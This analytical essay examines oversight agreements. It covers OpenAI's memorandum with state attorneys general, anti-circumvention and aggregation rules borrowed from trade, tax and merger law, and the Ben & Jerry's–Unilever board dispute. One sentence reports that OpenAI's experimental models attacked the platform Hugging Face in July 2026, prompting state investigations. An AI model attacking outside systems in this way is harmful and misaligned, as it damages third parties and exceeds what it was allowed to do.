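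Paragraph 8 contains the mission-only rule, which applies only to safety and security decisions. Whoever decides whether an issue is about safety therefore also decides which duty the directors owe. For example, classifying a product launch as a commercial matter takes it outside the rule. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

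Paragraphs 9 and 11 protect the nonprofit's safety committee. Under paragraph 9, a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send the attorney general this contract and any material amendments "promptly", which could mean after an amendment takes effect. Under paragraph 11, the nonprofit must give "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's authority. An amendment that narrowed this authority would presumably fall under both paragraphs. Neither paragraph sets a number of days or specifies who decides what is material, and in practice OpenAI will decide first. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

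**Paragraphs 14 and 15** concern directors. Within a year, one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026, and *OpenAI Report Card* counts two such directors out of eleven. The paragraph does not specify how long the second director must keep serving only on that board. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board determines whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgement, so the people under scrutiny apply the test, as they do for materiality.

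Paragraph 19 contains the main notice duty. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware's version omits the headquarters move. Because the duty depends on the nonprofit's consent, a change that needs no consent may never trigger it.

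Paragraph 20 is the best-drafted part of the memorandum. A notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. The attorney general can keep experts under contract and recover reasonable costs from the nonprofit, but not from the PBC, so the charity pays for scrutiny of the business. These funding and completeness terms are tied to the four events in paragraph 19. They do not clearly cover a cut to the committee's authority, which could matter far more than a new head office.

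The attorney general's right under paragraph 20 to prompt further information also applies only to reviewing those notices. For other matters, the memorandum provides regular meetings and "timely information". These provisions did not settle the questions that arose after OpenAI's experimental models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served a subpoena. California sued, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public material.

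The memorandum has no end date, and paragraph 27 allows termination only if both parties consent in writing. These terms protect the memorandum strongly, but the powers it describes less so. If the nonprofit gave up its Class N shares, the memorandum would remain in force, but the control in paragraph 2 and the approvals in paragraph 7 would end.

### Ten possible changes

The table applies California's text to ten hypothetical changes. Numbers in brackets are paragraphs.

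| Possible change | Must the nonprofit approve? | Must the attorney general get notice? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the PBC's mission | Yes (7) | Yes, 21 days (19) | Very little |
| Deleting the mission-only rule for safety decisions | Yes, because it is in the same charter article as the mission (7) | Perhaps (19) | Whether this changes the "mission" |
| Giving up the Class N shares | Its board decides alone (2) | Probably, 21 days (19) | Whether this is "consenting" to a change of control |
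| Creating new stock that votes on directors | Yes, except for some Class B stock (7) | Yes, if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights (19) | How far the Class B exceptions reach |
| Listing publicly | Not for the listing itself | Not for the listing itself | Whether the new share structure triggers 7 or 19 |
| Amending the committee's contract to cover fewer decisions | In effect yes, as a party to the contract (9) | Yes, if "material" (9, 11) | How early, and who decides |
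| Reading "safety" more narrowly without changing any document | No | Probably not | Whether a new reading changes the committee's "authority" |
| Halving the committee's staff | No, though it can demand reasonable resources (13) | No | Whether an understaffed committee still has an "effective" approval right |
| Putting the second separate director on the PBC's board in year three | It would make the appointment itself (2) | No | Whether paragraph 14 still applies after the first year |
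| Moving the PBC's headquarters to Texas | Not on the list (7) | Yes, 21 days (19) | What happens if the PBC never asks for consent |

The agreement is strictest about changes to the mission and to share rights, which require a formal document and which lawyers would notice anyway. It offers the least protection if the committee loses staff or OpenAI reinterprets a word. Outsiders most need notice of those changes because they leave little trace.

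OpenAI confidentially filed for a public listing in June 2026, according to Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. The nonprofit could partly answer this request by publishing any approval it gives under paragraph 7.

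### Twenty-one days

In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said that his office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half. His successors would have 21 days to review a change of control. Delaware's review began on 9 October 2024 and took just over a year, and the state hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

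The comparison makes the clause look somewhat worse than it is, because the eighteen months covered two different plans and long negotiations. OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction only on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the memorandum is dated 27 October, so the last stage took about two weeks. An attorney general who already knows the company and has experts under contract could do a lot in 21 days. The nonprofit may also consent well before a deal closes, which would leave more time to sue.

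But the two weeks were enough only because of the months before them. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff and half-yearly ones with the nonprofit's directors, where OpenAI could raise a plan early, but nothing clearly obliges it to. OpenAI can also choose the filing date. If it filed a complete notice on 11 December, the 21 days would end on New Year's Day. The attorney general can ask for more information, but the 21 days keep running while OpenAI prepares an answer, unless the original notice was incomplete. A longer notice period for plans not raised in advance, or a right to extend the period, would have burdened OpenAI little in ordinary years.

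### What the attorneys general secured, and the objections

The attorneys general judge the deal against OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Jennings lists three aims: putting the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keeping the nonprofit in control, and treating it fairly in money and access to technology. Bonta says the concessions he won ensure that charitable assets serve their purpose and that safety comes first. The deal's text supports much of this. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair may attend all PBC board meetings.

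Delaware's account describes advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but this overstates the 21-day duty, which covers only changes of control, changes to the mission and reductions in Class N rights. Most people would call a new rule for dismissing the chief executive a significant change, but it isn't clearly any of these.

Critics focus on who holds the approval rights. In LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation says there are "a bazillion conflicts of interest" when the same people can sit on both boards. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wants the safety committee to be more independent. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, sees a "pretty active role" for the committee on paper but says much depends on its members and their ties to OpenAI.

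Boards are often reluctant to refuse requests, and the overlap between these two boards makes the problem worse. When the PBC asks for approval under paragraph 7, most of the people who consider the request as nonprofit directors will have already considered it as PBC directors. They owe a different duty in each role, and the memorandum requires annual training on this, which the PBC's own compliance officer helps to provide. An approval right is much weaker when nearly the same people make the request and decide on it, which is a good reason to give the attorneys general fuller notice.

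OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, though only briefly, and the safety committee's chair has since testified that the committee formally requested two delays to models. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore overstated his case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business.

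The coalition Bell belongs to wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit instead. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, set a precedent by giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Independence would have removed the conflict between the boards. But the new nonprofit would have had no power to stop a model's release unless it also received approval rights over the PBC.

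### A stronger version of paragraph 11

A few sentences and a baseline schedule would close most of the gaps around the committee:

> OpenAI may not reduce the committee's authority, information, staff or budget below the level in the Schedule until 60 days after the Attorney General receives a complete notice. The period pauses while a request for information is unanswered. A new interpretation of "safety and security" counts as a reduction if it prevents the committee from reviewing any decision it could previously review. OpenAI will report every change to a document in the Schedule within seven days, whether or not it considers the change material.

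This would cover the amended contract, the narrower reading of "safety" and the staff cut. It gives the attorney general no veto, so the state office would not be managing OpenAI. The sentence on interpretation would cause the most trouble, because people reinterpret words without announcing it and sometimes without noticing. The committee's chair, who sees what reaches the PBC's board, would probably have to flag such changes.

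OpenAI might have refused these terms, leaving the attorneys general to decide whether the terms were worth a lawsuit. A drafter with little leverage should at least insist on the seven-day report. It places almost no burden on the firm, and it means the overseer doesn't have to rely on the firm's opinion of what is material.

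## Treating a series of small steps as one change

A firm can report every change promptly and still dismantle an overseer's power if each change is too small to need approval. Drafters can guard against this with an anti-circumvention clause, which covers methods the agreement does not list, and an aggregation rule, which treats a series of small steps as one change. Both need to be in the text because courts tend to hold parties to the words of a decree and may not supply what the drafter left out.

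### Purpose and effect

An anti-circumvention clause has to define when an otherwise lawful act counts as circumvention. The definition can depend on why the firm acted or on the act's effects. Article 13 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses both criteria.

The Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platform companies that meet thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13(1) forbids a company to split up its services "in order to circumvent" those thresholds. If a company divided an app with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each, the European Commission would have to show that the company did so to avoid the thresholds. Article 13(4) bans companies that are already gatekeepers from any behaviour that "undermines effective compliance" with their duties, including through the design of a screen, and the Commission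 has to show only that the behaviour had this effect.

A test of effect suits an oversight agreement better than a test of intent. Erosion often happens without a plan, and where there is a plan, the board will probably record it as an efficiency measure. But almost any reorganisation affects an overseer in some way, so the clause also needs limits. Some such limits have developed in trade law over decades.

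An anti-dumping duty is an extra tax on imports sold at unfairly low prices. A foreign producer can try to avoid it by shipping parts and assembling them somewhere else. The US Congress legislated against this in 1988 because it was concerned that circumvention was increasing (Dunn, 2026). The U.S. Code's *Prevention of circumvention of antidumping and countervailing duty orders* (2023) lets officials extend a duty to the parts if the assembly is "minor or insignificant" and the parts make up a significant portion of the product's value. Officials look at investment, research, production facilities and the value of the work done. They don't have to prove what the producer intended, but they do consider whether imports of parts rose after the original investigation began, which is fair evidence of intent.

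The statute also covers products that did not exist when the duty began. Officials compare the new product with the old one on physical characteristics, uses, buyers' expectations, sales channels and advertising. An extra function takes the product outside the duty only if it is the product's main use and accounts for a large part of its cost. Puccio and Erbahar (2016) explain in *Circumvention of Anti-dumping* that such rules are necessary because, if the law defines a product narrowly, a producer can escape the duty by changing the product just enough to fall outside the definition. An agreement that lists an AI firm's models by name has the same weakness, and the list will be out of date within months.

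The European Union's Regulation 2016/1036 on dumping uses a test that falls between purpose and effect. The Commission must find a change in the pattern of trade that comes from a practice with "insufficient due cause or economic justification" other than the duty. It must also find continued dumping, and either injury or a weakening of the duty's effect. The justification test concerns reasons, but officials can apply it without examining internal communications, by considering whether the practice would make business sense without the duty.

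In trade law, a good enough justification excuses the producer. It should not excuse a firm under an oversight agreement, because a reorganisation that saves real money can still leave the overseer unable to see what it needs to. The firm should still have to ask for consent, though a good reason might persuade the overseer to give it, or a court to impose a lighter penalty.

### An assembly example

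Under the EU regulation, an assembly operation can count as circumvention only if parts from the country subject to the duty make up at least 60% of the total value of the parts. It never counts if the value added during assembly is more than 25% of the manufacturing cost.

Suppose the EU taxes bicycles from country A, and a producer there opens an assembly plant in country B just after the investigation begins. Each bicycle contains €200 of parts, of which €140 come from A, and assembly adds €40 of value. The table compares this plan with two ways of changing it.

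| | Original plan | Buy more parts elsewhere | Do more work in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from A | €140 | €115 | €140 |
| Other parts | €60 | €85 | €60 |
| Value added in assembly | €40 | €40 | €70 |
| Manufacturing cost | €240 | €240 | €270 |
| A's share of the parts | 70% | 57.5% | 70% |
| Value added as a share of cost | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25.9% |
| Circumvention under the assembly rule? | Yes, if the other conditions hold | No | No |

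Fixed numbers let honest manufacturers know whether they comply, but they also let others work out how little they need to change. Moving €25 of purchases per bicycle is enough. The rule still has some effect, because the producer has to give something up to get below the threshold, but an overseer that relied on numbers alone would soon find firms operating just below them.

Courts may reject an attempt to stretch a specific rule, as the EU's General Court did on 4 March 2026. The Commission had extended an EU duty on hot-rolled stainless steel from Indonesia to steel that a Turkish company, Çolakoğlu, had rolled from slabs. It called the rolling a "completion operation", which the regulation treats as a kind of assembly. The General Court annulled the extension as far as it concerned Çolakoğlu. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026*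 (2026), the General Court held that assembly means putting several parts together, whereas a slab is a single input. It also found that the 60% test would be pointless with only one input, and that the need to keep duties effective could not override clear wording.

However, the court added that the Commission could have examined the rolling under the regulation's general definition of circumvention. The Commission has appealed. MLex's *EU Commission's appeal against Çolakoğlu Metalurji court win published* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that completion can include processing a single input. Whoever wins, a drafter who combines a list with a general rule, as with notice triggers, should state that the list does not limit the rule. The overseer must still remember to rely on the general rule.

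### The step transaction doctrine

American tax courts have long decided when several transactions are really one. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can combine formally separate steps and tax the whole. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax result, in which case the court may ignore the stops. Courts have used three tests to decide when to combine steps.

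The strictest test, **binding commitment**, combines steps only if the parties were already bound to take the later ones when they took the first. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company moved part of its business into a new company and offered the new company's shares cheaply to its own shareholders. It offered about 57% of the shares in 1961 and the other 43% in 1963. The shareholders would have escaped tax on the 1961 offer if it had been part of a distribution of at least 80% of the shares. The Court refused to combine the offers because nothing in 1961 bound the company to make the second, although it had told shareholders to expect one within about three years. If an offer the company was free not to make could count, nobody could have known in 1961 how to tax the first one.

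Under the **end result test**, the steps count as one if the parties intended the final result from the outset. In *King Enterprises, Inc. v. the United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1969), the juice company Minute Maid agreed to buy Tenco, a maker of instant coffee, in September 1959 and merged it into itself the following spring. One of the sellers wanted the purchase and the merger treated as one transaction to owe less tax. Nobody had been obliged to complete the merger, and no document from before the purchase announced it. But Minute Maid's general counsel had already suggested to the company's president that it merge its subsidiaries, and the merger promised large tax savings. The court inferred that Minute Maid had intended the merger all along. It rejected the binding commitment test as a general rule because taxpayers could avoid the whole doctrine by never committing themselves.

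Under the **mutual interdependence** test, a court combines steps if the early ones would have been pointless without the later ones. The facts of the Tenth Circuit's *Associated Wholesale Grocers Inc v. United States* (1991) fit it well. A wholesaler wanted to sell one supermarket to its manager and also claim a tax loss of about $2.35 million on the holding company that owned it. The two sides signed two agreements on the same day. Under the first, the holding company merged into the manager's company, which paid mainly with a $9 million promissory note. Under the second, which took effect immediately afterwards, the wholesaler bought back everything except the supermarket. The court treated the two as a single transaction and denied the loss.

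The binding commitment test would be of almost no use to an overseer, and The Tax Adviser says courts seldom apply it. The end result test is more useful if the overseer can see board papers, which is one reason to require them in every notice. The interdependence test is easier to apply from the documents alone, but it doesn't combine steps that each have some use of their own. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* describes a 2010 case in which a conservation group held three options to buy a company's land. The group could use any of them separately, depending on what funding Congress provided, so the court refused to combine the sales. Many corporate restructurings would also involve steps that are useful separately. For example, moving a safety team to a subsidiary can be sensible even if the firm never sells the subsidiary.

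Courts also tolerate some planning to avoid a rule's precise conditions. The Tenth Circuit discusses an earlier case in which Granite Trust sold or donated 22 shares in a subsidiary to avoid a rule that would have barred it from claiming a loss. The plan worked because the shares had really changed hands and the rule set specific conditions.

All three tests depend on a connection between the steps that existed from the start. They do little to stop management from cutting 5% every year simply because each budget is tight. To cover that case, an agreement needs a rule that adds up the cuts whether or not anyone planned them.

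### Adding up acquisitions

Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats two or more deals between the same parties within two years as one deal, dated to the last of them. A seller therefore can't avoid notification by selling a company to one buyer in pieces that are each too small to notify. The Commission doesn't need to prove that the parties planned the deals as a series, but the rule doesn't cover a buyer who acquires ten small rivals from ten different owners.

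Australia's rule, in force since January 2026, requires that buyer to add the target's Australian turnover to that of other businesses it bought in the previous three years, if they sell the same or substitutable products. One of the main thresholds is A$50 million in turnover for the target, where the combined group has at least A$200 million. Under this threshold, a large retailer that buys three rivals with A$20 million each within three years would not have to notify the first two deals, but it would have to notify the third, which brings the total to A$60 million. Purchases of businesses with turnover under A$2 million don't count.

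Australian takeover law is more relaxed about buying a company's shares gradually. Nobody may normally go above 20% of a listed company's votes without making a takeover bid, but a holder who has had at least 19% for six months may add up to 3 percentage points every six months. A holder starting at 19% can therefore pass 50% with the eleventh purchase, five years after the first. Including the initial six-month wait, this takes five and a half years.

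The allowance limits the speed of the change but not its size, because it compares each purchase with the position six months earlier, not with the original 19%. That may be acceptable in a stock market, where other shareholders can watch the holding grow and sell if they don't like it, but an overseer has no shares to sell. The holder may also control the company well before reaching 50%, since many small shareholders never vote.

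The United States mostly tests deals one at a time. In September 2021 the FTC published a study of acquisitions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft from 2010 to 2019 that fell outside merger notification. Excluding hiring deals and patent purchases, it found 616 worth at least $1 million, or about twelve a year for each company. Of these, 94 exceeded the size threshold but were apparently exempt for other reasons. The other 522, or 85%, were too small. Nine of those would have crossed the threshold if the price had included deferred and contingent pay for founders and key staff, so how a deal's size is measured matters as well as where the threshold is set.

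The study shows how much a deal-by-deal threshold can miss, but not how many of the deals did any harm. It also doesn't show how many an Australian-style rule would have caught, which depends on how many involved competing products. The DMA avoids the threshold problem by requiring gatekeepers to tell the Commission about every planned merger or acquisition in the digital sector, whatever its size. Reporting takes firms little effort and gives the Commission the figures it would need to add the deals together.

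An aggregation rule must also define which changes to count together. The EU's merger rule groups deals by the parties, and Australia's groups them by the product. A March 2026 judgment on immigration detention, *Aroja*, suggests a better link for oversight agreements. Finland had detained a Moroccan man three times to deport him, releasing him in between, and EU law sets an initial limit of six months on such detention. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state must add together all detention that serves the same deportation decision, because restarting the count after each release would make the limit meaningless. It also held that whether periods are added together must not depend on circumstances such as whether the man had cooperated, because that would make the law too uncertain. In an oversight agreement, the equivalent link is the entry in the baseline, so all cuts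 to the same power or resource count together, regardless of who made them or why.

### A clause for an AI firm

The following clause combines both tools. The Schedule is the signed baseline, and the overseer could be a safety committee or a public authority.

> (1) The company may not, whatever its intentions, use another company, a new name or a series of steps to reach a result that would need the overseer's approval if reached directly in one step. (2) This agreement covers any model, product or business that does substantially the same work as one in the Schedule. (3) Before reducing anything in the Schedule, the company must add up all reductions to that item, including the proposed one. It needs the overseer's approval if the total would reach 10% of the original level within any five years, or 20% since the agreement began. Increases do not cancel reductions unless the overseer agrees.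 (4) Steps count as one if they belong to one plan or would be pointless without each other. The overseer may presume this for steps less than a year apart, unless the company shows otherwise. (5) Filling vacancies, and moving staff or work without reducing the overseer's access or authority, do not count as reductions. (6) The company may ask the overseer whether a plan needs approval. The overseer must answer within 30 days of receiving a full description and is bound by its answer. A failure to answer does not count as approval.

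Suppose the Schedule records that a safety committee reviews all of the firm's model releases, about 40 a year, and directs 50 safety testers. The firm carries out the restructuring below over nearly three years. Under an ordinary agreement, with a 10% threshold for each change and a list of covered models, the firm could argue that no step needed approval.

| Step | Taken alone | Under the clause |
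|---|---|---|
| March 2027: the firm creates a subsidiary for business customers | No loss | No approval, unless papers show a plan for the later steps (4) |
| November 2027: four testers move to the subsidiary, outside the committee's direction | 8% of testers | No approval, but the 8% counts from now on (3) |
| June 2028: the subsidiary releases an adapted version of the firm's main model under a new name | The new model is not on the list | The committee reviews the release (1, 2) |
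| February 2029: three more testers move | 6% of testers | Approval needed, because the total is 14% (3) |
| October 2029: the firm sells 60% of the subsidiary, which by then makes 12 of the 40 yearly releases | A sale of shares, with no change to the committee's powers | Approval needed, because 30% of releases would leave the committee's reach (1, 3) |

Without the clause, the committee ends up with 43 testers and sees 28 of the 40 releases. With it, the committee keeps reviewing the subsidiary's models and can refuse the sale or require the buyer to sign the same agreement. It still loses the first four testers, because the clause lets the overseer block the latest step but not reverse earlier ones. A stricter clause that allowed reversal would protect the baseline better, but the firm could never be sure that a finished change was final.

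The clause also has a gap, because paragraph 3 counts each item separately. A firm could cut the number of testers, the budget and the number of releases under review by 9% each without reaching any threshold. Adding these percentages would mean little, because they measure different things. Paragraph 4 helps if the cuts belong to one plan. Otherwise the overseer has to argue under paragraph 1 that the cuts together amount to something that needed approval, and it might well lose.

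### Vagueness and fair warning

Some of the clause's wording is vague, especially "substantially the same work" and "one plan". The tax doctrine is also still vague after decades of cases. The U.S. Court of Claims conceded in 1969 that no universal test existed, and Sancilio (2016) warns that confusion once mostly confined to judges' passing remarks may now determine who pays statutory penalties.

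Vague wording does less damage if it determines only whether the firm must ask. Under the DMA, the Commission can respond to circumvention by specifying what the gatekeeper must do, though it can still impose a fine. An oversight agreement could make such an instruction the normal first response and reserve penalties for firms that ignore it or hide a change.

Fair warning is a more serious concern, and it was behind the rulings for Çolakoğlu and against the shareholders in *Gordon*. A firm should not discover in 2030 that a routine transfer in 2027 was the first step of something forbidden. Paragraph 3 deals with this fairly well, because the firm can keep a running total and know how much it has left. The presumption in paragraph 4 is harder on the firm, which must prove that two steps were unrelated.

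EU sanctions law has a similar presumption. In the *EM System* case, two Lithuanian banks froze a company's accounts because a person on the sanctions list owned half of it. The Court of Justice held in March 2026 that the banks must presume control at 50%, so that they can act before the money disappears, but that the company must have a real chance to disprove it. Paragraph 4 would also be fairer with a time limit similar to the DMA's. According to the Council of the European Union, Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that two of its services had met the DMA's thresholds, but argued at the same time that neither was an important gateway. The Commission then had 45 working days to assess the argument.

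### The effect on ordinary business

Zhou (2023) describes how the EU and the United States created anti-circumvention rules in the 1980s against Japanese companies' "screwdriver" plants, which did little more than assemble imported parts. He objects that the EU now uses these rules against companies from emerging economies that are moving production abroad, as companies elsewhere have long done. An AI firm could make a similar complaint. It reorganises constantly, and if managers had to consult a lawyer before moving any safety tester, they might stop making even the moves that would improve safety.

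Safe harbours, which list changes that never count, remove most of this burden. The EU's 25% rule for assembly and Australia's A$2 million floor are examples. Paragraph 5 exempts moves that leave the overseer's access and authority unchanged, which should cover most reorganisations. A firm would try to claim this exemption for other moves too, so it should still log every move it claims is exempt.

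Advance rulings help with the harder cases. Minute Maid asked the tax authorities about its planned merger on 5 January 1960 and had an answer by 25 February. But the ruling covered only Minute Maid's own tax, which was all the company had asked about, and one of the sellers was still in court nine years later. An overseer's answer will likewise protect the firm only for the plan the firm described. If the overseer has too few staff to answer within 30 days, the firm has a legitimate complaint, but paragraph 6 as drafted gives it no remedy.

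### How far to look back

There is no natural period for adding up changes. Australia uses six months for shareholdings and three years for mergers, and the EU's merger rule uses two years. The DMA goes back eight years when it counts formal findings of non-compliance, three of which count as systematic. With a 10% threshold, a firm that wanted to cut as much as possible without approval could remove 9.9% of the original level once in each period:

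| Look-back period | Cuts in 20 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 1% |
| 5 years | 4 | 60% |
| 10 years | 2 | 80% |
| Since the agreement began | 1 | 90% |

A two-year period may be long enough to catch a company sold in slices, but it would give an overseer almost no protection over two decades. Counting from the beginning protects the overseer best, but the firm eventually uses up its allowance and has to ask about every small cut, including cuts that make up for mistakes by managers who left long ago. The model clause is a compromise with two limits. The five-year limit catches rapid change, and the 20% limit stops slow change at the third cut, so at least 80% remains unless the overseer agrees to less.

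## Protecting the overseer's seats, staff and money

Approval rights and aggregation rules work only while the overseer has independent members with the information and money to use them. A firm can leave all of the overseer's formal powers in place but change who holds them or make them too expensive to use. The table lists the usual weak points. Standing, the last entry, is the legal right to bring a claim.

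| Weak point | What the firm can do | Protective clause |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Refuse a nominee or leave a seat empty | The overseer's members choose new members, who take office automatically |
| Removal | Dismiss members who object | Only the other members, or an arbitrator, can remove a member |
| Eligibility | Invent a qualification that sitting members lack | A closed list of disqualifications, fixed at signing |
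| Term limits | Count past service, so that several members leave at once | Limits fixed at signing, with staggered terms |
| Code of conduct | Make members sign a new code or leave | A dated code attached to the agreement |
| Budget | Delay or cut payments | An indexed sum, paid in advance into an account the firm can't touch |
| Legal counsel | Choose the overseer's lawyers or refuse to pay them | The overseer hires its own, from a reserve the firm has already funded |
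| Information | Withhold papers or discourage staff from talking | Direct access to named staff and documents |
| Standing | Argue that only the firm can enforce the agreement | The overseer signs as a party and can enforce every term |

Nearly all of these have come up in the long dispute between the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and its owners.

### The 2000 merger agreement

The consumer-goods group Unilever (2000) announced in April 2000 that it would buy Ben & Jerry's for $326 million. Birchall recounts in *'They ain't got no soul'* (2026) that the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, agreed on condition that an independent board would keep overseeing the company's social mission. Cohen's *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022) reproduces the merger agreement.

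Section 6.14 created a board of eleven. Seven were "Class I" directors, mostly from the existing board, who would choose their own successors. A firm called Meadowbrook Lane named two more. Unilever, through a subsidiary, named one and appointed the chief executive, who also had a seat. Directors served one-year terms, but Unilever had to elect the candidates each class chose. It could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked in writing.

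The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority of its members reasonably found the action inconsistent with the brand. Unilever ran finance and operations and made the final decision on the annual business plan. It could also replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

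The veto had two limits that mattered later. It covered only the chief executive's actions, not Unilever's own, and the right to stop marketing didn't include a right to publish anything.

Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, thought the board's permanence made the deal unusual. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The former directors quote him in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), their joint brief with the company's charitable foundation. The brief gives the fullest account of what followed, but only from one side, and no court has yet tested most of it.

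### From the West Bank decision to a second lawsuit, 2021–2024

The arrangement held for about twenty years. By the directors' account, the board kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever supported the decision at first, but on 29 June 2022 it announced that another distributor would sell the ice cream there. Within a week, Ben & Jerry's directors filed the *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), alleging that the board had not consented.

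The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and work with it in good faith. It also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian almond farmers. The directors signed the 2000 version of Unilever's code of conduct. The board's formal position was now stronger than before the dispute.

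A year later the board and the company's managers drafted a call for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. The brief alleges that Unilever blocked it, threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members, and then blocked three more statements on Gaza. Unilever's chief executive was more relaxed in public, telling a television interviewer that the board's members "sometimes" give their views (Fortune, 2024). The directors sued again in November 2024, and say that two months later Unilever stopped an Inauguration Day post because it mentioned Donald Trump.

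Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's, and its lawyers call the statements partisan. Both sides can cite the mission statement attached to the merger agreement, which describes the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan" but also commits the company to supporting nonviolent ways to achieve peace.

### The chief executive and the foundation's money, 2025

On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace the chief executive, David Stever. The directors say Unilever made this decision before the committee it had to consult existed, then gave them four days to respond. Their brief quotes a performance review that criticised Stever for giving in to the board's demands. Unilever says that Stever resigned and that the directors refused to take part in the consultation.

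The board could not have kept Stever even if the consultation had been perfect. His departure probably also affected the board's access to information, since other managers could see what had happened to a colleague who cooperated with it.

The merger agreement protected the foundation's money better, for a time. It required charitable contributions of $1.1 million a year, rising with prices and sales, for at least ten years. After that, the contributions had to continue unless the foundation's "activities and performance" stopped being "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, and about $5 million a year by 2025. The condition took effect around 2010, but Unilever seems not to have used it until 2025, when it ordered the first audit in 24 years and withheld most of the money due that May.

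Ben & Jerry's management said the foundation's trustees had declined to fix weaknesses in financial controls and governance, BNN Bloomberg reported. The trustees called these claims unfounded. According to the brief, Unilever has never shown them the audit report, so the claims are hard for outsiders to judge. The trustees also say the new owner later asked for trustee term limits and restrictions on criticising the owner. The merger agreement already barred trustees from disparaging Ben & Jerry's, but it had no term limits.

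### Six directors in six weeks

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. But on 23 October its chief legal officer had sent the directors seven allegations against Mittal, the chair, and said they made Mittal "ineligible" to serve. The directors rejected all seven in *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2025).

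New governance rules followed between 12 and 15 December. They limited directors to nine years, including past service. Mittal, a director since 2007, left immediately, and the terms of Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson ended on 31 December. Directors also had to sign a new code of conduct, and the other three independent directors refused. By 23 January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained. The directors say Magnum also changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without independent members.

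The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission, before the last of them left. They say in their brief that Magnum's chief executive called this "excellent news", and that Magnum refused to seat Miller days later, relying on bylaws it had amended after his appointment. Look (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director* that Magnum denied blocking a new director.

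The foundation joined the lawsuit in March. On 15 July it said it would suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless a court ruled in its favour. It also had to leave its offices, and Reuters (2026) reported that its legal challenge would probably continue into 2027. Magnum told Harvey (2026) that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

### The August 2026 ruling

On 21 August, Manhattan federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the judge relied on the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, which did not let the directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf.

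The directors had argued that this reading made their powers worthless, because only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could sue Unilever for breaking its promises to Ben & Jerry's. Castel acknowledged that the board's powers were "in tension" with the limits on its right to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). But he held that the agreement listed all the board's powers, and that suing on the company's behalf was not among them.

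This is a harsh result, but section 9.07 of the agreement makes it hard to avoid. It sets out who, apart from the companies themselves, may enforce which promise:

- Any director who was in office just before an alleged breach can enforce the rules on removing and appointing directors. A rejected nominee can enforce the appointment rules too.
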